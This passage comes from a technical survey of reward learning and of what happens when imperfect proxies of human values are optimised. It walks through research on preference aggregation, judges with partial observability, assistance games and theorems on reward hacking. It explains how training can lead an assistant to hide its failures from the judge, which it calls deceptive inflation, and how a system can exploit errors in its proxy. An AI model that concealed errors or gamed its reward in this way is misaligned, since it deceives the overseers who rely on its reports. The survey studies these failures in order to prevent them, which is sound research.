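B may still be the right winner. Suppose the majority's utilities are 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C, and the minority's are 10 for B, 9 for C and 0 for A. The average utility is then 9.4 for B and 6 for A. If the majority's utility for B were 1 instead of 9, every annotator would make the same choices, but B's average would drop to 4.6 and A would be the best answer. Nobody who sees only the comparisons could distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method restricted to such data can always recover the ranking by average utility.

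The loss can fall on a minority with a lot at stake. In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from customers who are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

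Random errors distort the fitted ranking much less. If each judge's opinion of an answer is its average utility plus independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility under mild conditions. Errors from lapses of attention may therefore cancel out, but the effects of differences in income or instructions might not.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores. Half the comparisons in their dataset rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom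 end of their distributions did so for 13%, and it ranked the more helpful of two harmless answers higher 66% of the time, against 68% for the ordinary model. This is an improvement, but ranking by the bottom end gives most weight to whoever likes an answer least, which is a choice about how to combine people's interests.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

An assistant that browses the web or runs commands does much of its work out of the user's sight. Lang and colleagues assume that a judge considers what might have happened, given the visible part, and gives the average score across those possibilities. Standard training treats that average as if it were the score for what really happened.

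In one example, an assistant installs software and can switch off error messages. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5, doing nothing is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything is broken. A judge who sees no message might think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing. The judge then scores the empty log at −0.6, far above the −5 for an error message, so the assistant learns to hide its failures.

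Lang and colleagues prove that errors of this sort follow a pattern. On average over what a system does,

apparent utility = true utility + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose that training produces a system that looks as good as possible to the judge, but the truly best system looks worse. The trained system then has higher apparent utility and lower true utility than the best one, so the judge must either overestimate the trained system's utility more than the best system's or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

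Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. If an assistant installs a package without printing anything, a suspicious judge may think the assistant did nothing. Training can then favour an assistant that fills the log with details the judge would rather not read. Telling judges to be more suspicious may therefore lead to fewer hidden errors but more cluttered logs.

If developers knew what the judge believed, they could credit each score to the events the judge had in mind. Some uncertainty can remain even then, and Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for all the changes to the utilities that would leave every judgement unchanged. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether error messages were on or off, so the feedback determines only an average of the two cases. A utility function with a huge bonus for success with messages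 off, and a large enough penalty for success with them on, would fit the feedback perfectly. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck.

Developers cannot infer both a person's beliefs and their values from choices alone. *Policy Alignment*, an online essay on learning human values, explains that this is impossible even if the person is perfectly rational. Someone who ignores a possible disaster may think it very unlikely or may care little about its consequences, and both explanations lead to the same decisions.

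Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more realistic model of beliefs. People rarely assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, but they do notice features. In this model a judge's score is the sum, over all features, of how much of the feature the judge sees times how much the judge likes it. In one example, a child called Alice scores stories. A story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lesson gets 1, and a story with three units and two units gets 4. Writing n and m for the value she puts on each feature,

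n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1

Alice likes non-linear stories and dislikes morals. Two more stories show that she likes scariness (1) and dislikes rule-breaking (−2). These four preferences are enough to predict her score for any story with these features.

The method can work even when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer scores four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Because the reviewer has never knowingly judged a flaw, the scores are compatible with any value for flaws, even a positive one. If the reviewer then scores a fifth piece of code and notices a flaw in it, the scores determine the value of a flaw. A developer who knows what the reviewer overlooked can apply that value to the first flaw.

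But someone has to know both what the reviewer overlooked and which features the code really has. For output that no human can assess, finding this out is most of the original problem. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of values and judgements that the exact model allows, and if no ambiguity remains. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the proposal is preliminary and they did not test it.

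### Means mistaken for ends

Even a judge who sees everything may reward something only because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes the taste and wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

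Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that giving a system a little credit for useful intermediate steps can lead to the worst possible result. With illustrative numbers, a system waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity, takes a preparatory step with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100, and then starts waiting again. Each round takes about 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. The system can also stay at the preparatory step forever, receiving −1 each time.

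Suppose the proxy is right about everything except the preparatory step, which it scores at 5 instead of −1. On the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while going on to the goal earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step. The system therefore stays and never reaches the goal again. Its true utility is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities are rare enough.

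Common methods of reward learning can produce such a proxy. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position, but the standard model assumes that they count only the rewards within the clip. If each clip shows a single step, the fitted reward for a position equals the total reward the judge expects from there on, up to a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of this total and the position's own reward.

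In a 2018 study of Atari games that Marklund and colleagues cite, a system learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a fitted reward function. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They expect trouble wherever a system can rarely revisit the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. The danger is greater for a system that acts over a long period than for one that writes a single answer. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a remedy that changes the model of the judge. The revised model scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the value of its final position, and learns both from people's choices.

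### Treating judgements as evidence

The usual procedure fits one function Û and then optimises it as if it were U. A system could instead keep a probability for each candidate U and treat everything people do as evidence about which is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalised this idea as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human. The paper proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its probabilities for θ.

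In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better by teaching the robot than by doing what is best at that moment. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people never teach in this way, so it can infer the wrong preferences from anyone who is trying to be helpful.

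The robot also gains from asking questions when it is uncertain. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie who was unsure what Midas wanted could have asked whether he meant food too.

A reward function that an engineer writes down can also count as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that engineers choose functions that work well in the environments they have in mind:

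P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Suppose she trains a robot on grass and dirt paths, and it later encounters lava. The true reward function might give lava −100 or 0. Since there was no lava in training, both possibilities explain the reward function she wrote equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about lava. If it also avoids risks, it goes around the lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive straight through. In simulated grid worlds, the cautious method did substantially better than the literal one.

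The calculation needs a list of possible true rewards and a prior probability for each, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit. The robot cannot be uncertain about a reward that is missing from the list. Its caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar ground that was safe.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a human build a house without seeing the blueprint. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed, probably because it had to learn both to guess the goal and to act on that guess from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next actions, and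 a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

AssistanceZero built 26% of the house when working with a simulated human and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3% and saved the human about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one misplaced block, it would remove others like it.

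These results show that assistance games can work on problems far more complex than toy examples, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game. The game also supplied a U, since a computer compared each block with the blueprint during training. The assistant learned what goals to expect from a collection of real houses. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by having a second model judge whether the assistant has completed the user's task. That judge would be another Û, but because it would know the task, an assistant would gain less by merely fooling the user.

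### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods depend on a model of how people behave, and if the model is wrong, the system can become certain of something false. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether a man with a gambling habit values betting, and assumes that he is twice as likely to place a bet if he does. If it starts with even odds, then after 20 bets it will put the odds that he values betting at about a million to one. If he is betting from compulsion, each new bet makes the assistant more confident in its mistake. It also loses its reason to ask him, because it asks only when it is uncertain. *Policy Alignment* points out that a system confident in its own plan can always dismiss people's objections as irrational.

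One reply is to use better models of people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that no longer requires the human to be rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found in simulations that a robot learns best if it expects the human to be moderately rational. It learns nothing from the human's actions if it expects them to be random, and too many different goals predict the same actions if it expects perfection.

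Another option is to learn the model of the person from data. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models of human builders. Models that assumed people maximise reward predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast, while those that imitated recorded play predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people. But the researchers knew what each player wanted because they had supplied the blueprints, so they could tell a mistake from a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when nobody has that information, as with the gambler.

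Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the judge's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong utilities. This is reassuring when the model is imprecise, but not when it leaves out an entire bias, such as compulsion.

*Policy Alignment* proposes not separating people's utilities from their beliefs. The system would instead estimate what people, with their own beliefs, would want it to do. If it expected a plan to turn out well but knew that people expected a disaster, it would not go ahead. A commenter objects that a system that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, whatever its owner thinks. The author replies that the owner would want this only if they had good reason to trust the system's beliefs about lotteries, and that without such a reason nobody should want a system that acts on those beliefs. The system would still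 need normative assumptions to decide which of people's apparent wishes are mistakes.

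## Mathematical results: what happens when an imperfect proxy is optimised

Any proxy will differ from U somewhere, and several groups have tried to prove how much that matters once a system optimises the proxy. Some of their theorems imply that almost any error leads to disaster, while others guarantee an improvement. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the error and about how far the system can go to get a higher score.

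### Features that the proxy leaves out

Many proxies include only some of the things that matter, usually those that are easy to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes and assumes that people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. In the paper's example, a company that recommends articles cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Its proxy includes only the first two.

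They prove that if the optimisation settles on some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase revenue. The system would therefore not have finished optimising.

In the example, U is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. U is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so U is about 14.1.

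Whether this is a loss depends on where the company started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem assumes compactness, which roughly means that, for any chosen level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below the chosen level.

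Neth examines the condition with a smaller example. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and U = x + y. The proxy counts only x. Neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit the world to states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state within this limit has about 3.32 of each feature, so U is about 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), and the system first uses up the spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness.

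| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | U |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Most of the damage comes at the end, where the proxy barely changes. At (4, 2), a small gain in happiness reduces beauty by four times as much, and at the last step by nineteen times as much.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, U starts at 4 and the system ends in the same corner with 4.25, so people are slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other. The theorem describes what would happen if beauty could fall far enough, but here it cannot fall below zero. Neth finds the condition too weak in this respect.

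The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. One can map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness then fails, but the system still ends in the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3).

Neth offers two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state that maximises U has some omitted feature above its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, the best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) but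 fails for one at (2, 2).

Neth considers Actual Balance plausible for much of the real world. A university department that counts publications already produces some significant work, and no number of trivial papers would make up for losing all of that work. This condition requires only an ordering of outcomes.

In the example, the proxy's optimum has 2.4 less utility than the best state, so measuring beauty and maximising U directly would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units of utility. But Neth's results cover only the end of the process. They don't show how soon utility starts to fall, and they assume that nothing except the optimisation changes the world.

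Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss in their model. If the system has to keep the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in U. In Neth's example, holding beauty at 3 would stop the system at the second row of the table, with a utility of 6.58. However, it is hard to make a system leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

People could also revise the proxy as the world changes, but the system would need some restriction in the meantime. If it were free to waste resources, it could do great harm before the first revision, and the best guarantee would come from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine revision with a requirement that the system keep the attributes omitted from the proxy constant. At each step the proxy covers two attributes, those where a unit of resources adds the most and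 the least to U. Repeating this leads to the best state that the available resources allow. Neth objects that someone would have to measure every attribute and its effect on U, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

Neth suggests that we stop optimising when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether U is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell because the effects may appear late and a decline may have other causes.

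### Rare errors and the KL penalty

The systems in these models can move to any state they can afford. In language-model training, the KL penalty makes it costly to move away from the original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this is enough to prevent harm from a flawed proxy. They write the proxy as a sum:

Û = U + error

The effect of optimising an imperfect proxy depends on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare among the original system's answers. The tail is heavy if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

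Suppose training makes answers with an error above t more common, until they make up a fraction 10/t of all answers. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy score, however large t is. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for a heavy-tailed case, where the original chance of an error above t was 1/t³, and a light-tailed case, where it was e^−t.

| Error above (t) | Share of answers after training | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
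|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy-tailed error, the divergence needed to add 10 points approaches zero as the errors get larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same happens for every heavy-tailed error with a finite average. A system can therefore have an enormous average score while barely diverging from the original. If U has a light tail, such a system is no more useful than the original, because it nearly always behaves the same way. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With the light-tailed error, adding 10 points requires a divergence of at least about 7.6 nats.

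They also prove an optimistic theorem. If U and the error are independent and both have light tails, and U has no upper limit, then the optimal system's average utility rises as the penalty weakens, and grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

The same difference appears without the penalty. Suppose developers keep only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, much as best-of-n selection does. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average utility of the remaining answers returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. Average utility instead rises without limit if the error is independent of U and has a light enough tail.

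To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, which implies a light tail, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

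This is mildly reassuring about those two models. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and newer sources of reward may behave differently. A developer can also rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward.

The independence assumption is the weaker part of the optimistic theorem. It would fail if, for example, longer answers were both more useful and more overrated. Kwa and colleagues think it does fail in practice, and they warn that weaker assumptions that look sufficient often are not. Their pessimistic theorem also has a gap, because it shows that a bad system with a small divergence exists but does not show that training would find it. They think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case utility might also increase.

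### Proxies that work on ordinary behaviour

Developers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the cases they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this into their definition of a proxy, whose scores must have a positive correlation r with U across the situations a base system encounters and the actions it takes. The base system might be a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a system with lower utility than the base system.

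In one example, designers use a few self-driving cars to improve the flow of traffic. They want to reduce total commuting time, and their proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. This correlation no longer holds when a system optimises speed.

The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong about things the base system never does. An earlier definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, covered only proxies that nobody could hack, and almost no proxy met it except a rescaled U.

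Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy score minus a penalty for leaving the base system's behaviour gives a lower bound on the improvement in U. One can derive such a bound from their definition. Let G_Û be the trained system's gain in average proxy score over the base system and G_U its gain in utility, each in standard deviations of the base system's scores. Then

G_U ≥ (1/r) × [G_Û − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

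Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour is from the base system's. For each situation and action, one divides the new frequency by the old frequency and squares the result. χ² is the average of these squares over the base system's behaviour, minus 1.

The derivation splits the proxy into r times U and a remainder that is uncorrelated with U on ordinary behaviour. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a change in behaviour of size χ² can raise its average by at most √χ² standard deviations. The bound covers the worst case by subtracting the most the system can gain from the remainder.

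Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy score by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, utility must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound allows a loss of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. Above a χ² of about 2.8, the bound no longer guarantees that utility rises. The proxy that ranked the worst of twenty answers first has a correlation of 0.71 with U, but always choosing the answer it ranks first gives a χ² of 19, which is far too high for any guarantee.

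A χ² penalty also limits rare extremes that a KL penalty allows. In the heavy-tailed example, increasing the share of one kind of answer from one in a billion to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a χ² of about 100,000. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ², both for the situations a system reaches and for the actions it takes. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in language-model training, penalising the situations reached led to better true performance than the usual penalty on actions alone.

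The bound holds for any error distribution with finite variance, even if the errors depend on U, but it covers only small departures from the base system. If the trained system ever does something that the base system never does, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. It is therefore of little help for a system meant to discover new strategies. The bound also depends on r, which developers can only estimate.

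### How much information a safe proxy needs

A developer who wants a system to discover new strategies might try to give it a better proxy instead of keeping it close to known behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about U such a proxy must contain. Their agent learns how its environment works and then picks the policy that maximises the proxy. The proxy scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer must specify it before the agent learns about the environment.

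In this model, a wrong goal becomes dangerous when the robot is competent enough to pursue it. A robot with a randomly initialised control network doesn't know how to act, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be terrible for people.

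Let s be a safety threshold for average utility, somewhere between these two cases. Let a be the average utility from maximising the best reward function that contains no information about U, plus half a standard deviation. Finally, let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. A proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must then contain at least this many bits of information about U:

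(1/p) × [s log₂(s/a) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − a))]

When s is 0.5 and a is 0.001, the term in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 billion comparisons.

The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may be impossible in the agent's environment, so the designer has to describe alternatives until one of them is attainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

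These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the utility of one outcome provides no information about the utility of any other. Human values do not fit this assumption, because someone who knows that people dislike blackouts can judge many outcomes at once. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes into known categories. It assumes that all outcomes in a category have the same utility, and that the utility of one category provides no information about the utility of another. In this theorem, p is the chance of reaching a category.

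Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But their calculation treats the outcomes in a category as all attainable or all unattainable, which is implausible for broad categories. Suppose one category is "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", and a capable agent could achieve some version of it in nine environments out of ten. The minimum then falls below five bits, so the theorem no longer rules out a safe proxy, though one may still be hard to write. The result is therefore a serious warning only if people's values are too irregular for broad categories of this kind.

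A third theorem concerns agents with limited capabilities, which choose policies at random but favour those with a high proxy score. A KL penalty keeps the agent near the best policies that use no information. Assuming that some of the policies turn out better than others, Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than those no-information policies. Light optimisation helps on average because the proxy points in the right direction more often than not, but heavy optimisation exploits the proxy's errors. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't specify how much pressure to apply, and the improvement may be very small.

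A follow-up in November 2026 gives a more careful account of what counts as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that most theory compares a system with the best possible one, so a merely mediocre system and a disastrous one can both count as failures. They use two other reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what people would get from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. For η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

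value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small grid world where people have already moved things towards a good state, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has removed half the value people would otherwise have, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase also brings the value below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap between the baseline and orthogonal values.

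In the paper's Minecraft example, the orthogonal value is the value of a world made of random blocks. Such a world contains none of the city that a player spent months building, and it almost certainly doesn't contain the player's worst nightmare, a city of giant spiders. The definition therefore separates indifference to human wishes from malice. It also suits decisions about deployment better than the March paper's comparison with an uninformed policy, but it does not show when an agent would cause such a loss.

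### Proxies that pass strict tests

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how strictly developers would have to test a system's values before letting it act. It assumes that the trained agent has its own value function, and that developers deploy the agent if this function agrees closely enough with U. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it with ever more power brings U down to its minimum, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses.

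In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and the test limits the share of states where the two functions differ. One example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

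The agent is right about three out of four states but would still cause a crash. If people consider no state perfect, a test excludes every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no disagreement. With 30 switches there are more than a billion states, and one wrong value among them is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. If people consider some states perfect, the test can allow slightly more disagreement, because a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about all of those states.

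Cross and colleagues prove that when states vary continuously, no test of this kind excludes every catastrophic proxy, however rare the developers require differences above some tolerance to be. They construct a proxy that passes by copying U almost everywhere and adding a thin spike at the worst possible state, which then gets the highest score. A random sample of states will almost certainly miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

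In the third case, states are again described by attributes, and the agent cares about everything that people care about but may weigh it differently. A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Optimising some such proxy can lower utility to a given level if and only if that level is at or above the utility of some efficient state. Including every attribute therefore limits the damage but does not prevent it. In Neth's example, the proxy 20x + y counts both happiness and beauty, but optimising it still leads to the corner with no beauty and a utility of 4.25. No such proxy can do worse there, because every efficient state has at least that much utility.

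These theorems prove that some of the proxies that pass are bad, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spiked function as unnatural. Calculating that probability would require a distribution over the functions that training tends to produce. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. An error in how a proxy weighs two attributes is much less exotic than a spike, so I would not dismiss all three results on the ground that the errors they involve are unlikely.

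A spike also does no harm until a system optimises hard enough to find it. If the spike covers a billionth of the system's ordinary options, a system that picks the best of a thousand such options will find it about once in a million decisions. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A q-quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of options, ranked by proxy score, whereas a maximiser takes the highest-scoring option. With 10,000 options and q at 1%, the quantiliser chooses among the 100 with the highest scores.

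If the options come from a pool of ordinary behaviour, this limits the harm. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the pool, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what random choice from the pool would cause. With q at 1%, a disaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance in the pool has at most a one-in-ten-million chance, however badly the proxy overrates it.

This protection limits what a quantiliser can achieve, because it can only choose options from the pool. If the errors have heavy tails, its top 1% may consist mostly of overrated options that are no better than average. The ceiling also rises when harm requires several steps. With q at 1%, a disaster that takes three separate choices can become up to a million times as likely, because the factor of 100 applies to each choice.

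### Many requirements instead of one proxy

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses a large collection of specific requirements instead of trying to express everything in one proxy. Each requirement has its own measure of failure, range of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. The aim is to make a system unlikely to violate a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements.

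Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drive a little to the left or right for no particular reason, and a model can improve its average score by predicting these variations better. Rare hazards hardly affect the average, so a model that handles them dangerously may still score higher. With separate requirements, the car must imitate people well enough on ordinary roads and also avoid collisions in a set of hazardous situations. Imitating people better than required doesn't count, so it cannot make up for a collision.

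Developers can keep some requirements out of training and use them as a test. Suppose they measure failure on a scale from 0 to 1 and want to catch any system that misses more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem, 600 held-out requirements with 35 examples each (21,000 examples in total) are enough. A system that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 600.

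This guarantee holds however the system works and however developers trained it, provided they finished the system before choosing the test and drew the requirements independently from the population they care about. If they use the results to improve the system, they need new requirements for the next test.

The tests that Cross and colleagues study compare value functions at sampled states, so they can miss a spike that the agent will later seek out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua test what the finished system does, so the results show the failure if optimisation leads the system to a spike in one of the tested situations. But the certificate allows violations of up to 1% of requirements, and the worst failure could be among them. The results also won't show a danger that nobody represented in the population.

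Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements the last model failed. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it acts. They prove that it meets all the training requirements on average if some single model can meet every requirement with room to spare and ordinary training finds a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the requirements. With 600 requirements, a net margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 30,000 rounds of training. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the guarantee would not cover them.

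Neither theorem shows that a system which meets its training requirements will also meet new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system would have to be trained on before it did. They suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and look for missing ones, though it might share blind spots with the system it is helping to train.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

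Most of the pessimistic theorems assume that optimisation runs to its end. Omitted attributes reach their minimum only when the proxy reaches its maximum, and the spike affects the outcome only if the optimiser is strong enough to find it. Limiting the optimisation changes the result within the same model, as in Goldilocks' Law for the agent that otherwise needs billions of bits.

In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a system can go wrong while barely changing as measured by KL divergence. A limit on optimisation therefore has to be sensitive to rare, extreme choices, as both χ² and the quantiliser's cap on each option are.

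Assumptions about the error matter just as much. Kwa and colleagues find unlimited improvement when errors are light-tailed and independent of U. Cross and colleagues show that a single error can lead to catastrophe if it is placed where it does the most harm. The correlation bound allows for errors in the worst places, so it guarantees improvement only near the base system's behaviour.

Most of the pessimistic results also assume that nobody corrects the proxy after optimisation begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much revising the proxy can matter, but doing so requires people to recognise what has changed and how much they care about it.

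Developers can check some of these conditions without knowing U. They can estimate a divergence from the system's behaviour, set q and cap the reward. But the correlation r, the independence of the errors and the coverage of a set of requirements depend on U, so any estimate of them relies on another proxy.

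## Experiments in which a known score plays the ideal

Experimenters don't have the ideal utility function U, but they can choose a known function to stand in for it. A gold reward model is an existing reward model whose scores are treated as the true utilities during an experiment. It compares pairs of a system's answers and marks the better one in each pair. The experimenters train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those choices and optimise the system against it. They then score the results with the gold model. Because they can do this easily, they can record the ideal utility of each result, which a developer with a real system never has.

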